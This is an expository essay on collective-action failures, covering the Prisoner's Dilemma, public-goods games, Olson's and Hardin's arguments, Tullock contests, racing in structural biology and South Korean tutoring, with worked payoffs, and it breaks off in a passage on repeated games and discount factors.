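# Collective-action failures: why societies miss goals they share, and what this implies for technology races

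## Why people who share a goal can fail to reach it

A collective-action failure occurs when the members of a group each follow their own incentives and end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another the group could have reached. Fishing crews can overfish a stock they all want to keep healthy, and lakeside residents can keep using fertiliser that pollutes water they all want clean. This can happen even when nobody is malicious or mistaken about what would be good for the group, so these failures differ from ordinary conflict, in which people want different things, and from ordinary error. Economists and political scientists have studied them since the mid-twentieth century, largely with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Game theory can also be used to analyse races between companies or states to be first with a new technology,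 in which all the competitors might prefer a slower pace.

### Stable outcomes that nobody wants

Most of this work rests on the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one gains by changing their own choice alone. John Nash defined it in a one-page article in 1950, and according to *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004), game theory built around it has since become the most prominent unifying theory in the social sciences. When everyone in a country drives on the right, that is an equilibrium, and a good one. But the definition covers only changes that one person makes alone, so an outcome can be an equilibrium even though everyone would be better off if they changed together.

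The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it around 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked on military strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that gave the game its name. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same bargain. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate term. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only of a minor offence.

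In the table, silence is "cooperating" and confession is "defecting". The numbers are one player's payoffs, with higher numbers better, and the other player faces the same table.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 (reward) | 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | 5 (temptation) | 1 (punishment) |

If the other player cooperates, defecting gives a player 5 instead of 3. If the other defects, defecting gives 1 instead of 0. So both defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 3. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A player who alone switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0, while under mutual cooperation either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting. Any payoffs ranked in the same order, with temptation (5) highest, then reward (3), punishment (1) and the sucker's payoff (0), produce the same result.

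The argument also needs very little in the way of assumptions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player has to know only their own payoffs. Suspicion plays no part. A player who learned for certain that the other was going to cooperate would still earn more by defecting, so reassurance alone cannot solve the problem. (It can in the assurance game, where each player wants to cooperate if the others will, and it is easy to mistake one situation for the other.)

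The same entry also shows how a simple trade can be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each would prefer the other's. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, both end with 3 if they swap and 1 if they keep what they have. But someone who receives a cap and gives nothing ends with 4, while someone who gives a cap and receives nothing ends with 0. Markets work because traders have found ways around this problem, such as contracts, courts, and handing over goods and money at the same moment.

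### From two people to a group

The standard model for more than two people is the public-goods game, which experimenters often use. Four people each start with 20 tokens. They can keep a token, which is worth 1 to its owner, or put it in a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to each of the four, including those who put nothing in.

If all four players contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. The table shows what one player earns by contributing everything or nothing, depending on how many of the other three contribute everything.

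| Others who contribute | Earnings from contributing 20 | Earnings from contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Keeping the tokens earns a member 12 more in every row, because a member who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back only 0.4, although the group as a whole gets 1.6. A lone contributor earns 8, while a lone free rider, someone who enjoys a shared benefit but leaves others to provide it, earns 44. According to Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, the problem arises whenever a contributed token returns less than 1 to each member but more than 1 to the group as a whole.

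The bottom half of the table is less gloomy. If three people could bind themselves to contribute, they would earn 24 each, more than the 20 they get if nobody contributes. They would have to accept that the fourth person collects 44 without contributing.

The pot in this game is a public good, which means that no one can easily be excluded from it and one person's use does not leave less for others. National defence and clean air come close to this. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a groundwater basin, is also hard to keep people out of, but each person's use leaves less for the rest. *Sustainability and Common-pool Resources* (Carpenter, 1998) describes such a resource as one whose size makes it costly to exclude potential users. Because of this difference in use, people typically supply too little of a public good but take too much from a common pool.

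### Olson on large groups

Until the 1960s many social scientists took it for granted that people with a common interest would act on it, much as one person acts on a private interest. The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, denied that this follows. Anyone who achieves a group's common goal, Olson observed, has provided a public good for that group. (Olson used the term broadly, for anything that members of a group cannot feasibly be kept from enjoying, whether or not one member's use leaves less for another.)

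A tariff on imports raises prices for all the producers it protects, including those who gave nothing to the lobbying campaign. One producer's contribution also makes no visible difference to the campaign, so a self-interested producer keeps the money, even when fully convinced that the tariff is worth far more than the campaign would cost. Olson thought national states proved the point. They can draw on patriotism, a shared culture and the usefulness of law and order, yet no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

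Some groups avoid this failure because one member gains enough from the shared good to pay for it alone. Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of the group's benefit that goes to one particular member. That member gains F × V and, acting alone, pays C, so acting alone is worthwhile if F is greater than C/V. Suppose a flood wall costs 20 and is worth 100 to the people of a valley. A landowner who gets 30 per cent of the benefit gains 30 and pays 20, and so builds the wall without help. If ten households share the benefit equally, each would have to spend 20 to gain 10, so none of them builds it.

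A single large beneficiary may therefore provide for everybody, but provide too little. The landowner stops raising the wall once the next metre would cost more than the value it protects on the landowner's own land, even though the valley as a whole would benefit from a higher wall. The small households contribute nothing because they already have more wall than they would have bought themselves. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it could explain why large countries seemed to pay a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations.

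As a group grows, each member's fraction F shrinks, and even a few members together are less likely to gain enough to cover the cost. Organising also takes more work, because more people have to be found and bargained with. In groups of intermediate size, no member would provide the whole good alone, but each would notice if another stopped contributing. Olson left open whether members of such groups would keep one another in line. In a very large group, nobody notices a missing contribution. Olson concluded that such a group will not act on its common interest at all without "selective incentives", his term for rewards or penalties that each member receives depending on whether they contributed.

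Selective incentives can be coercive, like compulsory union membership, or positive, like a service open only to paying members. Olson argued that the big American lobbies of the time owed their funds and numbers to such incentives, not to what they achieved in Congress, and that their lobbying was a by-product. A members-only service attracts members because they can decide to join based on whether it is worth the fee, regardless of whether a tariff the group lobbies for would be good for the industry.

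Olson's direct evidence that small groups get more done was thinner. He cited John James's survey of a large bank, where the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. Figures like these show that organisations give decisions to small committees, but organisations may do so for speed or secrecy. The figures therefore do not establish that free riding would have made larger committees fail.

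### When numbers help

The main objection to Olson, made by the sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, is that his argument holds only for goods whose cost rises with the number of people who share them. Each newcomer to such a group reduces what a given contribution can do. But a bridge costs the same however many people cross it, and lobbying for a tax loophole may cost the same whether one company benefits or a thousand. Similarly, each additional polluter makes cleaning up pollution more expensive but doesn't raise the cost of campaigning for a law that makes polluters clean up.

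For goods with a fixed cost, a larger group is more likely to contain someone willing to pay. Oliver and Marwell imagine computer centres deciding whether to join an international network. At each centre, one user has to pay the whole fee, and only one user in a hundred has both the interest and the money to do so. The chance that a centre with n users includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for a centre with 10 users, 63 per cent for one with 100, and nearly 100 per cent for one with 1,000.

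A project can even need fewer contributors when the group is larger. In another of their examples, users contribute to a software package that costs $125, and the average user would give $5. If every user would give the same amount, it takes 25 of them to cover the cost. If a few would give much more than the average, the 15 most willing users can cover it in a group of 100. It takes nine in a group of 1,000 and seven in a group of 10,000, because larger groups contain more big givers.

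Olson had seen this possibility. A long footnote in his book grants that a large group could get a little of a good whose cost stayed constant as people joined, but dismisses the case as empirically trivial because the amount would be a minute fraction of what the group ought to have. On whether such cases are rare, Oliver and Marwell have the stronger argument, because government policy, which most lobbies and social movements seek to change, usually has this cost structure. Olson's point about quantity still holds for goods that come in degrees, like the height of the flood wall, but it has less force for all-or-nothing goods, like a bridge or the repeal of a law. Both sides agree that thousands of isolated people hardly ever solve a problem by each making a tiny, unnoticeable sacrifice. The people who do the work are a minority with unusual interest and resources who can find one another.

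*Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) locates the boundary between fixed and fully proportional costs for goals that a group reaches only if at least m of its n members take part. Each member knows their own cost of taking part but not the others' costs. If m grows more slowly than n to the power of two-thirds, the chance of success approaches certainty as the group gets larger, even without any organisation. If m grows faster than that, the chance approaches zero. Roughly, when a group becomes a thousand times larger, the number of active members it needs must grow less than a hundredfold for success to remain likely.

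Battaglini and Palfrey also ask how much an organisation can do if it has no power to compel or pay anyone. For large groups, the best simple design is to ask who would volunteer. If too few say yes, the organisers cancel the effort and nobody wastes their time. If more than enough say yes, the organisers randomly pick exactly m people, the number needed. Each person picked knows that the goal depends on them, and so has a reason to turn up. This helps a good deal in groups of up to several thousand. It does not solve the problem for a society of tens of millions in which success requires a fixed share of the population. In that case, the two economists conclude, somebody needs the authority to enforce participation.

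This theory assumes people are self-interested, but real people are less selfish than it requires. Weimann and colleagues linked laboratories at four German universities so that groups of 60 and 100 students could play the public-goods game together for ten rounds. Each euro contributed paid every member 2 or 4 cents. Olson's theory, as usually read, predicts contributions close to zero under these conditions. But the large groups provided the good about as well as groups of eight did, even though each euro contributed in the small groups paid every member 25 cents.

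Contributions depended on both the size of the group and the return to the individual. At the same return, groups of 100 gave more than groups of 60, and contributions fell sharply when the return was cut from 4 cents per euro to 2. Weimann and colleagues propose that people respond to how obvious the joint gain is, and a second series of experiments supported this explanation. If each member receives 2 cents for every euro contributed, that euro produces €1.20 in total for a group of 60 and €2 for a group of 100.

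Students playing for about €15 face a weaker temptation to free-ride than a company or government. The groups of eight used for comparison also cooperated only modestly, giving around 40 per cent of their money at first and less than 15 per cent by the end. Still, the experiment counts against the strict version of Olson's claim, that cooperation disappears once a single contribution becomes too small to notice.

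### Hardin's pasture

Three years after Olson's book, the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". His essay in *Science*, "The Tragedy of the Commons", became one of the most cited works on shared resources. It borrows a scenario from the nineteenth-century political economist William Forster Lloyd, in which herders graze cattle on a pasture open to all. Suppose there are ten herders, and one more cow would earn its owner 10 but do 15 worth of damage to the grazing. The ten herders share the damage equally, so the owner loses only 1.5 of the 10 and gains 8.5 overall, while the group as a whole loses 5. Every herder has the same incentive, so they all keep adding cows until the grass is gone.

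The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry identifies two differences between the shared pasture and the public-goods game that affect what a remedy has to do, though writers often treat the two as the same problem. First, a player in the four-person game gained 12 tokens by free riding however many others contributed. On the pasture, the temptation to overgraze grows as others hold back, because their restraint leaves better grass for anyone who doesn't. Second, the four players did best when everyone contributed everything, but herders who all kept their cattle off the pasture would waste the grass. They need a limit on grazing and a way to decide how much each herder may use.

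Hardin saw two solutions, private property and state control. If the pasture is divided among private owners, an owner who overgrazes bears the whole loss of 15 instead of a tenth of it. Under state control, an authority sets the number of cattle and enforces it. Hardin's main subject was population growth, and much of the essay argues for coercive limits on what he called the freedom to breed. In a later reflection, which The Garrett Hardin Society reproduces, he judged that the essay's biggest mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged". In his view, a managed commons might work or fail, under either socialism or private enterprise, but an unmanaged one was sure to end in ruin.

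That concession moves the blame from sharing itself to the absence of rules, and it raises the question of who can make them. Hardin offered two remedies, private property and state control. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented a third, communities of users who write and enforce their own rules. Hardin's remedies also have limits. Private property depends on keeping others out, which is by definition hard to do with a common-pool resource. State control requires a state with authority over the users, so it doesn't help when the users are themselves countries.

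A ruined pasture or an empty bay does not reveal which problem its users had. Crews may overfish because an extra catch pays whatever the others do, in which case they need a limit backed by penalties. They may overfish only because each expects the others to, though all would gladly stop together, and then credible inspection could be enough. Captains may care about catching more than other boats, in which case they would lose nothing they value if everyone caught less and the ranking stayed the same. Or crews may have loans due this month while the fish would take five years to recover, so credit is as much the problem as fishing. Several of these can be true of the same bay, and a remedy for one may not address another. Heavier fines do nothing about the loans, and a promise to hold back does little to restrain a crew that would profit by breaking it.

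## Competition for money and prestige

Fishing captains who care mainly about catching more than the other boats are in a positional race. This is a contest for rank, so one contestant's gain is another's loss, and the ranking stays the same if everyone tries harder. Companies bidding for a contract, families competing for university places and scientists hoping to publish first can be in a similar position. A contract goes to one bidder, and fame depends on being better known than other people.

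### How contestants spend most of a prize trying to win it

The American economist Gordon Tullock developed the usual model in 1980 to analyse lobbyists competing for a government favour. In a Tullock contest, n contestants spend effort to win a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. The losers do not get their effort back.

Suppose one contestant spends x and the others together spend S. If the prize is worth V, that contestant's expected net gain is V × x/(x + S) − x. Each extra unit spent raises the chance of winning by less than the one before, so the contestant does best to stop when the last unit adds one unit of expected prize, which happens when V × S/(x + S)² = 1. If all n contestants are alike, S equals (n − 1)x, and the equation gives x = V(n − 1)/n².

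With a prize of 100 and ten contestants, each spends 9. One chance in ten of winning 100 is worth 10, so each expects a net gain of 1. No contestant can do better by changing only their own spending. If the other nine each spend 9, spending either 8 or 10 gives an expected net gain of 0.99.

If all ten cut their effort to 0.9, each still has a one-in-ten chance of winning but expects to gain 9.1 instead of 1. But a contestant who goes back to 9 now supplies more than half of the total effort and expects to gain about 44, while the other nine drop to about 4.4 each. (Going up to 20 would be better still, with an expected gain of about 51.) The others then have reason to raise their own effort. Only when all ten put in 9 can no one gain by changing.

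| Contestants | Each spends | All together spend | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

As the field grows, each contestant tries less hard, but together they use up nearly the whole value of the prize.

The best level of effort here depends on what the others do, so this is not quite a Prisoner's Dilemma. Spending 9 is best against rivals who each spend 9, and spending 20 is best against rivals who each spend 0.9. As on Hardin's pasture, the temptation to spend more grows as others hold back, so an agreement to hold back is hardest to maintain when nearly everyone is keeping it.

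### Tiptoes, rats and hockey helmets

Several economists had described such races before Tullock wrote down his formula. Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on how they compare with what others have, such as a senior job or a house with an unspoilt view. Economic growth can't put everybody in the top tenth of earners, even if it gives everybody a better car. Hirsch compared the result to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. If employers use degrees to rank applicants, people may need ever more schooling to get the same job.

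In 1976 George Akerlof published a model of what he called the rat race. Employers in the model cannot see how able a worker is, but they can see how fast an assembly line the worker is willing to join. Able workers choose an uncomfortably fast line because on a slower one they would be grouped with less able workers and paid like them. The race comes from missing information, not from vanity or envy, and the workers would go slower if employers could observe ability directly.

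Thomas Schelling's 1973 example was the ice hockey helmet. Many players didn't wear one although they thought this was dangerous, partly because they believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Schelling quoted a player who thought it foolish not to wear a helmet but went without because the other players did. The player expected that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. A compulsory rule gives the players as a group what they want by removing each player's choice. The National Hockey League introduced such a rule for new players in 1979.

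Starting in the 1980s, Robert Frank extended the argument to household spending. People can compare houses, cars and interview suits more easily than free time, savings or safety at work. Frank concluded that families spend too much on what others can see and too little on the rest, and he proposed a tax that rises with a household's total consumption.

### "Meditations on Moloch"

The best-known popular account of such races is "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is a destructive god in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", and Alexander used the name for competition that makes everyone worse off although no one wants that result. It starts when competitors find they can do better by giving up something else they value. Those who give it up get ahead, and the rest fall behind or disappear. Once everyone left has made the sacrifice, their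 relative positions are about the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up. Competition then moves on to the next thing they could sacrifice.

*Moloch*, Ruby and Ravid's entry in an online reference work for AI safety researchers, gives the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications just to keep up with one another. They end up with less time for research and no more grant money. If they all promised to limit the hours they spend on applications, each would have a reason to break the promise.

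A contestant in Tullock's model can drop out and lose nothing, but Alexander was often describing competition for survival. The owner of a clothing factory may want to pay higher wages, but if that raises prices, customers will go to cheaper rivals and the factory will close. An industry full of generous owners could therefore end up with none, even if no owner becomes less generous.

Critics often say the essay gives a new name to an old point, that a Nash equilibrium can be worse for everyone than some other outcome. Ruby and Ravid themselves define the situation as "a bad Nash equilibrium". The critics are right about the theory, and the name also covers problems that need different remedies. In one of Alexander's imaginary examples, citizens give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day because the rest will kill anyone who stops. Nobody gets ahead by taking more shocks, so the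 citizens only need assurance that everyone will stop together. Assurance would not help the factory owner, whose rivals gain customers by cutting wages even if they know everyone else will pay well. The more useful part of the essay is its account of selection, which explains why replacing greedy competitors with kinder ones may change very little.

Alexander also asked why competition has not already destroyed everything people value, and gave four reasons. In times of plenty, people can spend time on art and friendship and still survive. Bodies have limits, so a slave owner who starves enslaved workers gets less work from them. Many competitions reward serving other people. A coffee plantation, for example, has to sell coffee that customers like and offer wages that workers will accept. Finally, people coordinate through laws, professional codes, religions and friendships.

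Alexander thought the link between winning and serving others was fragile. If a pesticide raised a plantation's yields but sickened customers who didn't know the cause, competition would push every plantation to use it. He expected technology to weaken the protection that comes from plenty, people's physical limits and the need to please customers and workers, leaving coordination as the main safeguard.

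Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on a personal blog, objects that people escape such traps all the time. In the country of electric shocks, a family could agree over dinner that the rule is absurd, trust each other to keep quiet, and then talk to friends, who would talk to theirs. Most real dilemmas also recur among people who will meet again, and few people are entirely selfish. Business rivals sometimes merge, as PayPal and X.com did in 2000. In a two-person Tullock contest, a merger would save the 50 that the rivals would have spent competing.

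These points count against Alexander's gloomier passages, but they apply best to small groups whose members can watch one another. Informal talks will not stop a thousand clothing factories from undercutting each other. A merger can also hurt customers, who benefited from the rivalry.

### The race to publish protein structures

Alexander relied on examples, several of them invented. To test whether competitors sacrifice something valuable, researchers have to measure it, but in most fields no one can score the quality of a piece of work separately from its importance. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) found an exception in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

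A structural biologist typically grows a crystal of the protein, exposes it to X-rays and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. The finished structure goes into the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that checks every entry with the same software. Hill and Stein combined three scores from these checks into a quality index. The scores, which don't depend on how interesting the protein is, measure how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the model fits data that the biologist set aside while building it, and how many improbable angles the protein chain has.

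Their theory of why scientists rush is a contest over time. A scientist who works for a time m on a project of potential importance P produces a result of quality Q(m), and expects a reward of

P × Q(m) × e^(−rm) × [πa + (1 − π)b].

Here e^(−rm) discounts later rewards, π is the chance of finishing first, and a and b are the shares of credit for coming first and second. Working longer raises quality but lowers the chance of finishing first. Scientists therefore stop earlier if a rival is likely, or if first place brings much more credit than second. Important projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important projects the most.

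To test this, Hill and Stein studied 20,434 proteins whose structures scientists had solved for the first time. They estimated each protein's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, using only facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Among ordinary university and company laboratories, they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with proteins at the 10th. The more important proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race between two teams, from a base of about 6 per cent. Scientists finished these structures two and a half months faster, compared with a typical time of 1.8 years, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

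Difficulty probably doesn't fully explain why the structures of important proteins are of lower quality. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as wide a range of proteins as possible, provide a better check. They care less about being first, and published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories. If difficulty were the whole explanation, their quality should have fallen just as much on important proteins, but it fell less.

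Quality also fell with importance among the structural-genomics groups, but by less. The two kinds of team did similar work on unimportant proteins, and the difference between them grew with importance. Treating that difference as the effect of competition, Hill and Stein estimate that racing cuts more than four months from the work on an important protein and lowers its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider these estimates conservative, because the structural-genomics groups may have raced a little too. The estimates assume that hidden difficulty rises with importance equally for both kinds of team, although the structural-genomics groups worked on smaller and less studied proteins.

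A survey experiment avoids that problem by assigning the level of competition at random. The 309 structural biologists who took part expected to finish an imaginary project in 11 months if a rival was very likely, and in 17 months if one was very unlikely. Their score for planned checks was also 3.4 per cent lower when a rival was very likely. Answers about imaginary projects are weaker evidence than real behaviour, and only about a tenth of the scientists contacted replied. But a survey of 8,237 researchers in fields from ecology to social psychology found a similar pattern in nearly every field.

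Other scientists later solved the same proteins again, which closed about three quarters of the gap in quality. An improved version took 3.1 years to appear on average. Improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting almost from scratch, at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The lower figure is based on the 18,963 repeats that brought a full improvement in quality, at $80,000 each, and the higher one on all 54,816 repeats, at $160,000 each. The lower part of the range is easier to defend, because some of the repeats improved nothing and scientists would have done others without any race.

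### Tutoring and birth rates in South Korea

Racing lowers the quality of work in structural biology. In South Korea, competition over education may lead parents to have fewer children. About three quarters of Korean schoolchildren take private lessons outside school, many at institutes called hagwons, where classes can run until late at night. Families spend about 9 per cent of their income on education for each child. The country has one of the lowest fertility rates in the world, at 0.78 children per woman in 2022.

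*Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2023; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024) links Korea's low birth rate to parents' spending on education. If parents care how their child compares with others, each family's spending pushes other families to spend more. Children become more expensive to raise, so couples have fewer.

The argument depends on families responding to each other's spending. The three economists tested this using curfews on hagwons. Several provinces moved the closing time from midnight to 11 p.m. or 10 p.m., most of them between 2011 and 2013. Few children from poorer families had been attending that late, so the earlier closing time directly affected mainly the rich. A 10 p.m. curfew cut spending among the richest 15 per cent of families by roughly 9 to 14 per cent. If poorer families in the same province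 then spent less too, they were probably reacting to the rich.

Kim and colleagues found that a 10 per cent cut by the richest families lowered private education's share of household spending by about half a percentage point among families in the poorer half, from an average of around 6 per cent. This evidence is only suggestive. Many provinces changed their curfews at about the same time, so the effect is hard to separate from national trends. When the economists allowed for differences between years, the estimate for low-income families was 0.049 with a standard error of 0.038, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Hagwons that lost wealthy customers may also have cut their fees, which would lower poorer families' spending without any change in the race for status.

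The economists then built a model in which parents choose how many children to have and how much to spend on each child's education. The satisfaction that parents get from n children is

φ(n) × log(h − χH),

where φ(n) rises with the number of children, h is their own children's skill as adults and H is the average skill of the top 15 per cent of children. The number χ (the Greek letter chi) measures how much the comparison matters. The curfew estimate helped to set it at 0.078, along with the rate of childlessness among the poorest families.

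Setting χ to zero removes the race from the model, and the average number of children rises from 1.92 to 2.45, or by 28 per cent. The poorest fifth of families change most. They spend 63 per cent less of their income on each child's education, and the share of them without children falls from about 5 per cent to less than 1 per cent. These figures describe women born between 1970 and 1975, who had about 1.9 children each, so they do not imply a 28 per cent rise from today's much lower birth rate. They also depend on the uncertain curfew estimate and on the exact form of the comparison.

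As a remedy, Kim and colleagues considered a tax on private education combined with payments to parents. The best mix for the present generation is a tax of about 22 per cent and a monthly allowance of $61 per child for 18 years. In the model, this raises the number of births by 11 per cent, cuts education spending by 39 per cent and benefits the average parent about as much as a 1.2 per cent rise in lifetime consumption would.

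In this model, tutoring makes children more productive, so less tutoring lowers the skills and incomes of later generations. On its own, a permanent 20 per cent tax on tutoring eventually reduces output per person by about 10 per cent. If tutoring mostly teaches exam technique, later generations would lose much less.

The effect on births also depends on why parents compete. In another version of the model, parents want their child to get a university place, rather than a high rank for its own sake. In this version, a 20 per cent tax without child payments barely changes the number of births, because more expensive tutoring offsets the effect of less intense competition. A 36 per cent tax combined with child payments raises births by about 12 per cent.

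### When a race is productive

Effort in Tullock's contest only shifts the odds of winning. Real effort often benefits other people too, as when rival AI companies give their customers better products. Suppose each unit of effort in the ten-person contest is worth b to outsiders. The 90 units the contestants spend are a pure loss if b is 0, but they give outsiders 180 if b is 2. In the second case, an agreement to cut each contestant's effort from 9 to 0.9 would save the contestants 81 in total, but outsiders would lose 162. Shops that compete on price would also like a truce, but competition law forbids one because customers would pay higher prices.

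A good deal of the effort that goes into scientific competition is useful. A structural biologist who works harder to be first produces knowledge that anyone can use, and sometimes speed matters more than polish. In 2020, scientists quickly worked out and shared the structure of the coronavirus spike protein, which vaccine developers used heavily. So Hill and Stein do not claim that science as a whole has too much competition. Rivalry may increase effort and reward the best researchers, even as it encourages secrecy and haste.

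Their work suggests that rushing wastes more effort when others can't build on the result. In 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of proteins from the eggs of more than 700 bird species. If he had rushed out half of it a year earlier, someone else could have added the remaining species without repeating anything. But a team that wants to improve on a poor protein structure has to start over. Suppose a good structure takes a year and a rushed one takes six months. If the first team rushes, a second team still needs a full year to produce the good one, so the field spends eighteen months on work that could have taken twelve.

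A race is also more useful while nobody knows who will succeed. Growing a protein crystal is largely trial and error, so several teams are more likely than one to get a crystal. Once one team has a good crystal, solving the structure mostly takes careful work, and a rival adds little except pressure to hurry. The effect of a race also depends on what it rewards. Biologists get credit for publishing first but often get none for fitting their model more closely to the data, so racing makes the fit worse.

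### Why caps and taxes can help every contestant

If the effort is mostly wasted, a limit can leave all contestants better off. With a cap of 0.9 in the ten-person contest, everyone spends exactly 0.9, because each would like to spend more, and each expects a net gain of 9.1. But a contestant could gain 44 by breaking the rule, so someone has to be able to observe the effort and enforce the limit. This is harder for tutoring at home than for helmets, since a referee can easily see when a player isn't wearing one. South Korea's government banned private tutoring in 1980, but a court eventually struck down the ban as unconstitutional.

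A tax reduces effort by making it more expensive. If the government charges 1 per unit of effort, a unit costs 2 in total, so each contestant halves their effort to 4.5 units and still spends 9. The tax alone leaves nobody better off, but 4.5 of each contestant's spending now goes to the treasury instead of into wasted effort, and the government can hand it back. If each contestant receives an equal share of the tax the others paid, their expected gain rises from 1 to 5.5. With a tax of 9 per unit, effort falls to 0.9 and the expected gain rises to 9.1, as under the cap.

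The difference between a cap and a tax matters more when contestants are unequal. Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 100, and a unit of effort costs the favourite 1 and the underdog 3. Without a limit, the favourite wins three times out of four and expects to gain about 56 after spending, while the underdog expects about 6. A cap of one unit each would make their odds equal. The underdog would then expect 47, but the favourite would expect only 49 and so has good reason to oppose the cap. A tax proportional to each contestant's spending would reduce both efforts by the same percentage and leave the odds at three to one. If the government returned the revenue equally, both would gain.

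Organisers can also shrink the gap between winning and losing, without observing anyone's effort. If the winner of the ten-person contest gets 55 and each of the nine losers gets 5, the total prize is still 100, but winning is worth only 50 more than losing. Each contestant then spends 4.5 and expects a net gain of 5.5. Some scientific journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have tried something similar by promising not to penalise a paper because a rival team had recently published the same finding.

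Structural biologists once had a custom that limited competition over the same protein. According to Hill and Stein, a team that had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, often in print, and other teams would usually leave that protein alone. Everyone could compete to grow the crystals, which was the uncertain stage, and the successful team then had time to work carefully. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and structural biologists now tend to keep their projects secret.

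## Long-term interests and short-term incentives

Structural biologists who left a rival's protein alone gave up a chance to publish first. In return, they could expect the same courtesy the next time they grew a good crystal. Such an arrangement lasts only if its members care enough about the future. A group can agree about what is best in the long run and still act against it, because whoever breaks the arrangement gains at once, while the losses come later and may fall on others.

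### How much the future has to matter

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely, with the same payoffs as before (temptation 5, reward 3, punishment 1 and sucker's payoff 0). Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects.

The discount factor, δ (delta), is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period from now is worth today. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 today, and the same payoff two periods from now is worth 8.1.

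A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every period. In today's terms that is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ has to be at least 0.5. With T for the temptation payoff, R for the reward and P for the punishment, the general condition is

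δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The same formula works for larger groups if everyone stops cooperating after a single lapse. In the four-person public-goods game, the temptation, reward and punishment payoffs are 44, 32 and 20, so δ must again be at least 0.5. In the ten-person Tullock contest, the payoffs for an agreement to hold back are about 51, 9.1 and 1, so δ must be at least 0.84 if a new prize comes up every period. If there is only one prize, the agreement cannot be sustained this way because there are no later rounds in which to punish a lapse.

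So far we have assumed that the other players notice a defection after one period. If they take L periods instead, the defector collects 5 in each of those periods before the payoff drops to 1, and the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 0.5. Players therefore have to be more patient when defections take longer to notice.

| Periods before the others react | Lowest δ in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Lowest δ in the ten-person contest |
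|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Delays are long when cheating is easy to hide, as with fishing at night or progress in AI development.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the condition is that a payoff received when cheating is discovered must be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, a payoff loses half its value if it is delayed by a little over seven years, so ordinary impatience would break this agreement only if cheating stayed hidden for about that long.

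Players discount the future more heavily if they may not be around for the consequences. Imagine a manager who also has a 20 per cent chance each year of leaving the job, and who gets nothing from the arrangement after leaving. Next year's payoff is now worth 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73, of this year's, so the value halves in a little over two years. The risk of bankruptcy has the same effect on a company, as does the risk of losing an election on a politician.

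Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both players defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain ending avoids this problem if the chance of another round is high enough.

### Why patience is not enough

Even very patient players may fail to cooperate. Under the folk theorem, many different outcomes can be equilibria of a repeated game if the players are patient enough. Broadly, any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if it gives each player a higher average payoff than the minimum the others could force on that player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this minimum is 1.

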